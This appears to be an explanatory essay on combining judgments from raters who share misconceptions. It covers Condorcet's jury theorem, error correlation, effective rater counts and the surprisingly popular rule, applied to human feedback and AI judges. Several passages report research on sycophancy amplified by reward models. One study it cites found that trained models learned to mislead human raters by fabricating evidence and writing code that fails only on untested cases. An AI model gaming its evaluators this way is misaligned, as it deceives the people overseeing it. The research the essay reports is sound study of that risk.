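# Recovering the Truth from Supervisors Who Share the Same Misconceptions

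## Why voting and averaging do not remove shared errors

Many decisions about AI systems rely on people or other AI models, called raters, to judge whether an answer is correct or which of two outputs is better. Because individual raters make mistakes, organisers usually collect several judgments of the same item and combine them by majority vote or averaging. This works well when mistakes differ from rater to rater, but badly when many raters share a misconception, meaning a false belief or a bias towards one wrong answer. Extra raters then repeat the error, which makes the verdict look more certain without making it more accurate.

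Political theorists, economists and statisticians have studied this problem in juries, electorates and expert panels, starting with a theorem from 1785. It matters for AI because developers train models on raters' judgments.

### Human feedback and the reward model

Human feedback consists of people's judgments of AI outputs, which developers use to train or evaluate a model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual procedure. A developer first trains a language model on examples of good answers. Raters then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, which is much easier than writing an ideal answer. The developer uses these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts raters' judgments by giving each answer a score. The standard assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that a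 rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is A's score minus B's. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model towards answers with higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started.

Voting and averaging estimate what raters prefer, and raters often do not prefer the true answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists common faults of preference data, including that longer answers look more helpful and that fluent wrong answers win. *JABER* (2026) describes a case in which an annotator picks the longer of two answers, which is wrong, and two further checks confirm the choice. The checks are good evidence for the label if they are independent but very weak evidence if the checkers also favour length, and the recorded votes are the same in both cases.

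Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace such a bias through training. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement with the error more common on those prompts and less common on the others. The experiment does not show where the bias came from, but Shapira and his co-authors suggest that some raters like a supportive tone and others hold the user's misconception themselves.

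Training can amplify even a slight bias in raters' preferences. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) calculate that if bias moves raters' preference for one answer over another from 50% to 53%, a reward model that fits the data exactly widens the score gap between the two answers by about 0.12. In their idealised model of the last training step, the odds of producing the favoured answer then rise by a factor of e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ at 0.1, the factor is about 3.3. These numbers are illustrative, and the size of the effect in real systems remains unmeasured.

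### Condorcet's jury theorem, in both directions

The case for pooling judgments goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern statement of his result. A group votes on a question with two possible answers, one correct. Each voter has the same probability of being right, which is greater than one half, and whether one voter is right is statistically independent of whether the others are. Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and tends to 1.

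If 101 raters vote independently and each is right with probability 0.6, an average of 60.6 vote correctly, with a standard deviation of about 4.9. The majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer vote correctly, which is about two standard deviations below the average, so the majority is right about 98% of the time. A large pool outvotes these errors because they are random and fall on different raters for different questions. But voting amplifies whichever way the raters lean. If each rater is right with probability 0.4, the same arithmetic applies with the answers swapped, and the majority is right about 2% of the time, far worse than any single rater.

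Competent people can have an average accuracy below one half. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked art professionals to estimate the prices of twentieth-century works. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had about a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, and the majority of the panel did so only about 10% of the time. Most works sell for less than $30,000, and professionals should take that into account when they judge an unfamiliar piece. But a vote counts this shared knowledge once for every voter, as if each had discovered it separately.

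Real sets of questions mix the two situations. Suppose raters are right 70% of the time on four fifths of the questions and 30% of the time on the remaining fifth, which contain some trap. A single rater is then right 62% of the time overall. A majority of 11 is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 very nearly 80%. Accuracy levels off there because a large majority gets almost every ordinary question right but almost every trap question wrong. On the trap questions alone, accuracy falls from 30% with one rater to about 8% with 11 and almost zero with 101.

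The vote count can't be used to tell when the majority is wrong, because votes split about 70 to 30 both on ordinary questions, where the majority is right, and on trap questions, where it is wrong. An organiser who knew only that raters are right 62% of the time on average, and who assumed their errors were independent, would expect a majority vote of 101 raters to be right more than 99% of the time.

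### Raters who see the same evidence

Raters do not err independently just because they cannot see one another's answers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a secret ballot stops one voter from influencing another, but the voters still share evidence, language, concepts and methods, and sometimes a hot or noisy room. These common causes make their errors correlated. If one voter gets a question wrong, that is some reason to think the evidence was misleading, and therefore that the next voter got it wrong too.

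In theory, one can restore independence by sorting questions into groups within which all the common causes are the same. But some of those groups will consist of misleading questions, on which voters are right less than half the time, and this violates Condorcet's other condition. The two conditions almost never hold together. A weaker theorem still holds if voters' accuracy is above one half by any given amount at least as often as it is below one half by that amount. Larger groups then still do better, but their accuracy levels off at the share of questions on which the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the share on which they favour neither answer, which is how the 80% ceiling above arises.

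Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, modify Condorcet's model, in which each vote depends directly on the truth. In their version, all jurors see the same evidence, and the truth affects their votes only through that evidence. They assume that each juror is more likely than not to reach the verdict of an ideal observer, who interprets the evidence as well as anyone could. As the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to match the ideal observer. But even the ideal observer may convict an innocent person if, for example, the wind has blown that person's hair to the crime scene. The probability that the majority is correct therefore tends to the probability that the evidence is not misleading, which is normally below 1.

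The cap holds even for unanimous verdicts. Suppose guilt and innocence start out equally likely, the evidence points the right way 90% of the time in either case, and each juror interprets it ideally with probability 0.6. By Dietrich and List's formula, ten guilty votes out of ten make guilt 89% likely. Condorcet's model would give 98% for ten independent jurors who are each right 60% of the time. Adding more unanimous jurors can raise the 89% only towards 90%, so a court that requires 95% could never convict on the votes.

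People who rate AI outputs are closer to this jury than to Condorcet's, because they read the same text under the same instructions and often look things up in the same places. But the model assumes that each juror tends to interpret the evidence correctly, which is too optimistic for raters. A shared misconception can also be a common misreading of good evidence, in which case the majority does worse than the cap. A better way of combining answers might recover the truth if some raters have avoided the misreading, but if the evidence misleads everyone, only new evidence will help.

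### What a correlated pool is worth

For judgments on a numerical scale, the loss from shared error has a simple formula. Let n raters each give a judgment with variance s², and let every pair of raters have the same correlation r between their errors. The sum of the judgments then has n variance terms of s² and n(n − 1) covariance terms of rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

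The part with n in it shrinks as raters join. The part s²r does not. An average of independent judgments would have variance s²/n, so one can ask how many independent raters would give the same variance as the actual pool. The answer is the effective number of raters:

n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

If the correlation between any two raters' errors is r = 0.3, 100 raters are worth about 3 independent ones. Ten raters are already worth 2.7, so the other ninety add very little, and no number of raters is worth more than 1/r, or 3.3. Clemen and Winkler (1985) established this result for experts' estimates in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, and *Why Are Experts Correlated?* restates it in this form.

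Survey statisticians use the same correction for people sampled in clusters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply it to a workforce of 1,000 raters in groups of 200 who share working conditions. With a correlation of only 0.1 within each group, the 1,000 raters are equivalent to about 48 independent ones. They add that nobody has directly measured this correlation among the people who supply human feedback. Measurements do exist for AI raters. For example, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine was worth about 2.2 independent raters.

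The effective number describes how much an average varies, but not whether it settles on the right answer. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that as a pool grows, the error rate of its majority vote approaches the probability that shared circumstances push raters' accuracy below one half. Correlation alone does not determine that probability. In the example with traps, the correlation between two raters' errors is about 0.11. A pool without traps has about the same correlation and the same average accuracy, 62%, if its raters are right 85% of the time on 32% of the questions and 51% of the time on the rest. With 101 raters, the majority in this second pool is right only about 71% of the time, which is worse than in the pool with traps. With ten thousand raters, it is right about 98% of the time, while the majority in the pool with traps is still right 80% of the time.

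A common statistical model assumes that each vote depends on two normally distributed factors, one shared by all raters and one private to each. In this model, any positive correlation between raters means that the majority will get some items wrong no matter how many raters vote. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows that if raters are each right 70% of the time and their underlying scores have a correlation of 0.3, the majority's error rate never falls below about 17%. It also shows that unanimous approval can become weaker evidence of quality if errors are more strongly correlated on bad outputs than on good ones.

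A bias common to all raters is a further problem, and it does not appear in the formula at all. Correlation measures how raters' errors move together from item to item. An error that is the same on every item does not move, so r can be zero while every rater is too generous by the same amount. If b is the size of the common bias, the average squared error of the pooled judgment is

b² + s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

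and no choice of n or r reduces the b² term. Suppose raters independently score essays out of 100, with a standard deviation of 20, and all tend to score 10 points too high. With four raters, the usual 95% margin is about 20 points either way, wide enough to include the correct score in most cases. With 100 raters the margin is about 4 points around a value that is about 10 too high. The larger sample has turned a vague estimate into a precise and wrong one.

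Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also separate bias from correlation, using preference data. If a fifth of the judgments come from conditions that shift preferences by 15 percentage points, the average moves by 3 points whether the correlation is 0, 0.1 or 0.2. Only the effective number of judgments changes, falling from 1,000 to 48 to 25 as the correlation rises. Recruiting raters whose errors are less correlated therefore does not reduce a bias that the new raters share.

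### Confidence, and what raters expect of one another

*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes experimenting with giving more weight to confident raters in human feedback. This corrects a shared error only if the raters who are right are sufficiently more confident than those who are wrong. Prelec and colleagues asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, although the capital is Harrisburg. They were about as confident as those who said no, so weighting the votes by confidence still produced the wrong answer.

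Averaging probabilities corrects a wrong majority only if the minority is much more confident. Suppose 65 of 100 raters choose the wrong answer with an average confidence of 70%. The other 35 must then be at least 87% confident on average to overturn the result. If the wrong raters average 80%, the 35 would lose even if they were all certain. People who remember only that Philadelphia is a large and historic city in Pennsylvania have what looks to them like good evidence that it is the capital, so they have no reason to hesitate. Prelec and colleagues proved that no rule using only votes and confidences can always find the right answer, even when the raters reason perfectly.

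The two groups did differ in how they expected other people to answer. Those who said yes thought nearly everyone would agree with them, while those who said no expected to be in the minority. A rater's estimate of how the other raters will answer is called a meta-prediction, and raters who know the right answer and expect to be outvoted are called an informed minority. They typically know the popular reason for the wrong answer and also know a fact that refutes it.

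*A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) gives a small example in which every rater is rational and the majority is still wrong. Two possible worlds, A and B, are equally likely at the start. Each rater receives a private clue, which points to A with probability 0.8 if A is true and 0.7 if B is true. A rater whose clue points to A rightly concludes that A is slightly more likely, at 53%, and votes for it. If B is true, about 70% of raters do this, and A wins the vote. The other raters put B at 60% and can use the same figures to predict that about 74% of raters will vote for A. A vote count records their votes for B but not their prediction that most raters would choose A.

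Meta-predictions do not help if there is no informed minority. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that when the available evidence is incomplete or misleading, the answer that fits it best may be false. This is the same limit that Dietrich and List describe.

### The order of work

To get correct verdicts from such a pool, the organiser should first measure how much of the raters' error is shared. This requires gold items, whose correct answers the organiser knows from a source other than the raters. If little of the error is shared, an ordinary vote is enough. Otherwise, the organiser should ask for more than a verdict, above all for meta-predictions (raters' predictions of how others will answer), and aggregate the answers by a rule that uses this extra information. The organiser must also pay raters in a way that rewards honest reporting, often without an answer key. Finally, the organiser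 should check the result against evidence from outside the pool, because when every rater holds the same misconception, there is no dissenting minority for the earlier steps to find.

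## Measuring how much of the raters' error is shared

To measure shared error, an organiser gives the raters gold items, which have known answers, and compares their mistakes. The items should resemble those the raters will judge later, because people may share a misconception about medicine and none about arithmetic. The answer key should come from a source such as a proof, a program's test results or an event that has since happened. If the people who write the key share the raters' misconception, a rater who repeats it counts as right and the shared error disappears from the results. Random errors in the key do less harm, at least when the raters make many mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten AI raters that were right about 63% of the time. Reversing up to 10% of the key at random raised their average error correlation only from 0.208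 to 0.226.

Each rater should judge every item without seeing the key, the other raters' judgments or the name of the system that produced the answer. If raters compare two outputs, the organiser should also shuffle the order separately for each rater. Otherwise, raters who tend to choose the first output will err on the same items, and the organiser may mistake this habit for a misconception about the content.

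### A worked example

Suppose three raters, X, Y and Z, answer ten questions with four options each. Wrong answers are in bold.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | A | B | C | D | C | B | D | A | C | B |
| Rater X | **B** | **C** | **D** | **A** | C | B | D | A | C | B |
| Rater Y | **B** | **C** | **D** | D | **A** | B | D | A | C | B |
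| Rater Z | **B** | **D** | C | D | **A** | **C** | D | A | C | B |

The organiser first calculates the error correlation for each pair of raters. If one rater is wrong on a share p of the items, the other on a share q, and both on a share j, the correlation is

(j − pq) / √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

Each rater is wrong on 40% of the questions, so two raters with unrelated errors would both be wrong on about 16%. X and Y are both wrong on 30%, so the correlation between their errors is (0.30 − 0.16)/0.24, or 0.58. The correlation is also 0.58 for Y and Z, but 0.17 for X and Z. The average is 0.44.

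The next measure is how often two wrong raters choose the same wrong answer. Across all pairs of raters, there are eight cases where both are wrong on the same question, and in six of them (75%) they give the same answer. If they picked at random among the three wrong options, they would agree 33% of the time. This measure is useless for questions with only two options, because two wrong raters always agree.

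Finally, with an average correlation of 0.44, the formula from the previous section puts the effective number of raters at 3/(1 + 2 × 0.44), or about 1.6. A majority vote gets six of the ten questions right, as many as each rater alone.

Ten questions are far too few in practice. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the effective number of votes stabilized after about 200 items, but those raters were wrong on roughly a third of them. Raters who are right 95% of the time make only about ten mistakes each in 200 items, so measuring how their mistakes overlap takes a much larger set.

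Some correlation arises simply because certain items are hard for everyone. To measure this effect, *Nine Judges* shuffled each rater's errors among items of similar difficulty, judged by how much 100 people had disagreed about them. The average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so this kind of difficulty explained little of it. The organiser should also count the gold items on which most raters choose the same wrong answer, because adding raters of the same kind will not correct those errors. Correlation misses an error that is the same on every item, so for numerical scores the organiser should separately compare the raters' average with the key.

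### Why agreement is not evidence of accuracy

In the table, X and Y agree on eight questions and are right on five of them. X and Z agree on only five but are right on four. So the pair that agrees more often is less reliable when it agrees. Two raters give the same answer when both know the right answer and when both make the same mistake, and nobody can tell these cases apart without gold items.

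The panel in *Nine Judges* was unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent errors would have produced a rate of about 0.02%. All nine raters were wrong on 51 items, and on 29 of these they all chose the same one of the two wrong answers. Unanimous answers were still more reliable than split ones, where the majority was right only 63% of the time. An organiser can therefore use agreement to decide which items to check first, but needs gold items to learn how often answers with a given level of agreement are correct.

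Counting every vote as independent evidence also distorts comparisons between AI systems. In one of Hossain and colleagues' examples, ten raters each judged 100 pairs of responses. A test that treated the 1,000 votes as independent found a significant difference between the two sets of responses (z = 2.03, where 1.96 is the usual threshold), but one that treated each pair as a single observation did not (z = 1.52). In the worst category, the tests disagreed in this way in 28% of the samples. Hossain and colleagues also found that when a small group of raters shares a weakness, the average correlation can fall while the majority vote becomes less reliable. The organiser should therefore look at the correlations for individual pairs of raters as well as the average.

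### Telling a shared error from a shared taste

The calculation above counts every departure from the key as an error. If the key only records what other people preferred, a taste the raters share, such as a liking for short poems, will be counted as a shared mistake. *Nine Judges* is open to this objection because its key was the majority opinion of 100 people on whether one sentence follows from another, and some of the sentences are ambiguous. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of those people agreed, the nine raters were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones. On RewardBench, a collection of paired answers with a fixed correct choice, they were equivalent to 2.0. Ambiguity therefore cannot explain most of the correlation.

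Shared error is harder to distinguish from shared taste in preference data. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of responses in terms of 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. Anthropic's crowdworkers had already compared the responses in each pair. Agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which response a worker chose. But no single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points, and the workers also favoured truthful responses. Some of the preference for agreement could be taste, because people may reasonably like to hear that they are right when they are.

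Sharma and his co-authors therefore ran a second test with 266 misconceptions. Five crowdworkers compared a response that argued persuasively for the misconception with one that corrected it and explained why. The workers had not voiced the misconception, so the false response did not flatter them, and they could not look anything up. They usually chose the correction, but less often on the harder misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, scored the false response higher in 45% of the hardest cases.

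*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Meta, makes the separation on a larger scale. It used an AI model to label whether the user's claim was valid and how far each response agreed with it. People chose the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic data, 8.6 in votes from the public site Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries.

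Valid factual claims produced gaps of 14.5, 14.2 and 4.1 points respectively, which are no cause for concern because agreement was appropriate there. On invalid claims about morals or personal relationships, the gaps were 3.4, 23.4 and −2.3 points. Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreement even more strongly when it was wrong, while the annotators in Community Alignment slightly penalised it. The bias depends heavily on who judges and what the organiser asks them to do. These figures rely on the AI model's labels, which matched the majority label from three of the paper's authors on 92% of 299 examples. If the model makes the same mistakes as the voters, it will label some false claims valid, and the shared error will look smaller than it is.

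A trained model's behaviour is a poor substitute for measuring its raters. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three measures of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and affirm their beliefs, to test three small open models at each stage of training. Training on preferences increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Most of it was already present after the models had learned from example answers. A model may therefore be sycophantic even if its raters were unbiased, and biased raters may have added little to what it had already learned.

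### When the answer itself misleads the raters

A persuasive answer can create a shared error, because every rater reads the same argument. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite earlier work in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive or wordy. They tested whether training makes this worse. In one task, the model answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. People had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other, a programming task, computer science and electronics students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked.

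Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. With a reward model trained on earlier human judgments of the reading task, raters' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, worse than chance. Among answers wrong both before and after training, the share raters accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. In programming, the error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The trained models learned to invent or select supporting evidence, and to write programs that failed only on cases the students did not try.

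The programming results also give a rough estimate of how correlated people's errors are. Two students' ratings had a correlation of 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with whether the program was correct. If correctness were the only thing connecting their ratings, the correlation between them would have been 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. Removing the effect of correctness leaves a correlation of (0.63 − 0.24)/(1 − 0.24), or about 0.5. At that level, no number of students would be worth more than two independent ones. A likely cause is that the students checked programs in the same way, with two or three simple tests each. But only ten students took part, and the models were 7-billion-parameter systems from 2023, far weaker than today's. The result shows that training can exploit a weakness that raters share, but not how often it does so in current systems.

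More time and internet access may not help if raters already know which answer the AI model favours. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) used questions on law, surgery and the invented language Lojban that few lay people could answer. In the first experiment, 192 people discussed such questions with an OpenAI model from 2023 before choosing between two answers. A randomly chosen half had first read AI-written arguments for both answers. Those who had not read the arguments were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model alone (75%). Those who had read them were right 73% of the time, not significantly different from the model. In an extended version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) add that the arguments improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong.

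In the main experiment, 106 freelancers received 48 questions each. They saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that such answers were usually but not always correct, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received research questions that GPT-4 had suggested. Accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without. Accepting every GPT-4 answer would have given 75%. Their confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after the research even when the answer was wrong, though by less than when it was right. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the answer and took this as confirmation.

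Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people talking to an AI model outperformed both unaided people and the model alone. Bowman's team credited strategies such as cross-examining the model. But on the factual questions, people sent fewer messages in conversations that ended in a correct answer (4.5 on average, against 5.6 for incorrect answers), and people who sent no messages did best. Recchia's team suggests that participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. That strategy outperforms both the person alone and the model alone only while people know things the model does not. The evidence is indirect, since harder questions may lead to longer conversations. The pattern also did not appear in a second task based on long stories.

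Recchia's team claim their negative results only for the simple methods they tried with lay raters. A sensible precaution for an organiser is to run some gold items twice, with different raters, once showing the AI model's verdict and once hiding it. The difference in error correlation between the two runs shows how much of the shared error comes from seeing the verdict.

### Shared errors among AI raters

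AI models are much easier to test than people. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions, and calculated how often, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer. The rate was 60% for 71 models on a Stanford leaderboard, compared with 33% for random choice, and 42% for 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, compared with 13%. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so some overlap above the random rate is expected, but overlap makes a majority vote less reliable whatever its cause.

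Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Kim and his co-authors also used some of the models to grade the rest. The graders overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it too.

Later studies calculated error correlations for panels of AI raters:

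| Source | Raters | Items | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges* | Nine models from seven developers | 1,000 sentence pairs | 0.39 | 2.2 of 9 |
| *Nine Judges* | The same nine | 1,000 RewardBench pairs | 0.44 | 2.0 of 9 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Five small open models, two prompts each | 1,133 RewardBench pairs | 0.21 | 3.5 of 10 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 400 RewardBench pairs | 0.56 | 1.4 of 3 |
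| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 300 safety comparisons | 0.60 | 1.4 of 3 |

The nine models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced theirs with much stronger models. The panel was right on 72% of the sentence pairs, no better than its best member. Independent raters with the same individual error patterns would have been right on about 94%. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the correlation to 0.46.

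*Nine Judges* also estimates that ten human labels on the same kinds of items are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. This comparison favors people because the labels came from the same pool of 100 annotators whose majority set the answer key, so any misconception that most of them held counted as correct.

Hossain and his co-authors tested the most recent models, though all three now have newer versions. On RewardBench, the three models were individually right 91 to 93% of the time but made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent raters would. Mistakes in the answer key could account for part of this. Suppose two raters are each right 95% of the time, with independent errors, and 4% of the answers in a two-option key are wrong. Both raters will usually be marked wrong on those items, which alone produces a measured correlation of about 0.4 between their errors. When strong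 raters all disagree with the key, the organiser should check the key before concluding that the raters are wrong.

A panel with a higher effective number is not always more accurate. Adding small open models to six leading ones raised the number on RewardBench from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on their own.

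The highest correlation in this literature, an average of 0.77, needs the most caution because the way error was defined inflates it. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now superseded, for the probability of "yes" on 568 forecasting questions that had since resolved. Spiro defined each error as the forecast minus the outcome, with "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. The same outcome therefore enters any two models' errors, which makes them correlated even if the forecasts have nothing in common. Suppose half the questions resolve "yes" and two forecasters pick probabilities at random, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each forecast a variance of 0.0625, so their errors have a correlation of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.0625), or 0.8. Calculating the correlation separately for questions that resolved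 "yes" and "no" would remove this effect.

Spiro contrasts the 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, citing a 2014 article by Mannes and colleagues. That range is unconfirmed, so it is not a reliable benchmark. A fair comparison would calculate human and AI errors in the same way on the same questions. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of shared error.

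## Choosing the answer that is more popular than raters predicted

People who thought Philadelphia was the capital of Pennsylvania expected nearly everyone to agree with them, while those who knew better expected to be outvoted. Prelec and colleagues built a voting rule on this difference. Their surprisingly popular rule is to choose the answer whose actual share of the votes exceeds the share that raters predicted for it. For a question with two possible answers, the organiser does the following:

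1. Ask each rater which answer is more likely to be correct.
2. Ask each rater what percentage of the other raters will choose each answer.
3. Average these predictions over all raters, however they voted.
4. Compare the average with the actual vote, and choose the answer that did better than predicted.

The actual shares of the two answers add up to 100%, and so do the predicted shares. If one answer is more popular than predicted, the other must be less popular, so the rule always picks one answer unless the actual and predicted shares match exactly. The organiser can use the rule on a single question, without an answer key or a record of the raters' past accuracy.

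### The Philadelphia example in numbers

Prelec and colleagues illustrate the rule with a simple model in which raters know roughly how people would vote if Philadelphia were the capital and if it were not. If it is the capital, 20/21 of people (95%) will say "yes". If it is not, some will have learned that the capital is Harrisburg, and only 2/3 (67%) will say "yes". All raters also know that Philadelphia is a large city, which on its own makes the odds 7 to 5 that it is the capital. Each rater also has a private clue, such as a memory of a geography lesson, which decides their vote.

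Raters work out how confident to be from Bayes' rule. For a rater whose clue points to "yes", the probability that "yes" is correct is

(7/12 × 20/21) / (7/12 × 20/21 + 5/12 × 2/3) = 2/3

The same calculation makes a "no" voter 5/6 confident in "no". Neither kind of rater is certain which case is the real one, so each predicts a weighted average of the two vote shares:

- "Yes" voters predict 2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 6/7, or 86% voting "yes".
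- "No" voters predict 1/6 × 20/21 + 5/6 × 2/3 = 5/7, or 71% voting "yes".

Philadelphia is not the capital, so two thirds of the raters vote "yes" and one third vote "no". Their average prediction for the "yes" share is 2/3 × 6/7 + 1/3 × 5/7 = 17/21, or 81%. "Yes" gets 67% of the votes, 14 points less than predicted. "No" gets 33% against a prediction of 19%, so the rule picks "no", which is correct.

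The rule changes the share of votes an answer needs to win. If a share y of the raters votes "yes", the average prediction for that share is 5/7 + y/7, so "yes" wins only when y is above 5/6. The threshold is this high because many raters would vote "yes" even if the true answer were "no".

### Why votes and confidence are not enough

Prelec and colleagues pair this example with the question of whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. They chose the numbers so that the votes and confidences are exactly the same as for Philadelphia.

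| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | No | Yes |
| Probability of "yes" before private clues | 7/12 | 1/3 |
| Share voting "yes" if "yes" is true | 20/21 | 2/3 |
| Share voting "yes" if "no" is true | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| **Actual share voting "yes"** | **2/3** | **2/3** |
| **Confidence of "yes" voters in "yes"** | **2/3** | **2/3** |
| **Confidence of "no" voters in "no"** | **5/6** | **5/6** |
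| "Yes" voters' prediction of the "yes" share | 6/7 | 1/2 |
| "No" voters' prediction of the "yes" share | 5/7 | 1/4 |
| Average prediction | 17/21 (81%) | 5/12 (42%) |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

An organiser who sees only the rows in bold has the same data for both questions, so any rule based on those data must give the same answer to both and get one of them wrong. More raters would not help, because the shares and confidences would stay the same. The raters' predictions of how others will answer differ between the two questions, and choosing the answer that is more popular than predicted gives the correct answer both times.

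The problem extends beyond these two questions. Prelec and colleagues prove that for any set of votes and confidences, one can construct a situation in which any given answer is true, provided that no rater has ruled it out completely. They start by assuming that the answer is true. For each group of raters with the same clue, they divide the group's share of the pool by the probability its members give to that answer, then rescale the results to add up to 1. The rescaled numbers are how common each clue must have been in general, before anyone knew which answer was true.

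Using the numbers in bold, suppose that "no" is true. The "yes" voters are 2/3 of the pool and give "no" a probability of 1/3, and dividing the first number by the second gives 2. The "no" voters are 1/3 of the pool and give "no" a probability of 5/6, so the same division gives 0.4. Rescaled to sum to 1, these results become 5/6 and 1/6. The implied starting probability of "no" is then 5/6 × 1/3 + 1/6 × 5/6, or 5/12. This is the Philadelphia example. If "yes" is true instead, the same steps give the Columbia example.

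The organiser can learn from raters' confidence how strongly they favour an answer given what they know, but not how many people would have voted for that answer if it had been false. Meta-predictions supply this missing information.

### Why the rule works

The theorem behind the rule concerns questions with two answers and makes the following assumptions:

- Raters have a common prior. They start from the same beliefs about how likely each answer is and how people would vote if it were true.
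- Once the truth is fixed, each rater's clue is an independent draw from the same distribution.
- Raters reason by Bayes' rule, and report their votes and predictions honestly.
- The pool is so large that chance has no effect on the vote shares.

If any raters vote for the wrong answer, the correct answer gets a larger share of the votes than raters predict on average.

The first of the proof's two steps shows that an answer gets more votes when it is true than when it is false. Raters who vote for an answer find it more probable than raters who vote against it. The average probability among its supporters is therefore higher than the starting probability, which is an average over both groups. By Bayes' rule, evidence that raises an answer's probability occurs more often when the answer is true. In the Philadelphia example, a "no" vote moves the odds of "no" from 7 to 5 against to 5 to 1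 in favour, a factor of seven, so "no" votes are seven times as common if Philadelphia is not the capital (1/3) as if it is (1/21).

Each rater predicts an answer's share of the votes by averaging the share it would get if true and the share it would get if false, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each case is. For the correct answer, the actual share is the higher of the two. The average falls below the actual share unless the rater is already certain of the truth, so no rater predicts too many votes for the correct answer, and those who are uncertain predict too few.

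The proof holds even if the correct answer lacks a majority. It also allows raters' errors to be highly correlated across questions, as they are when some questions contain traps. Within a single question, it assumes that raters get their clues independently, though all of them may be likely to get a misleading one. If 30 raters all read the same mistaken web page, they share one clue, and the theorem does not apply.

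Raters don't have to be perfect Bayesians either. Suppose each rater assumes that the answer they think more likely is correct, and predicts the vote on that basis. In the Philadelphia example, "yes" voters then predict that 95% of raters will vote "yes", and "no" voters predict 67%. The average prediction is 86%, which is higher than the actual "yes" vote, so the method still chooses "no".

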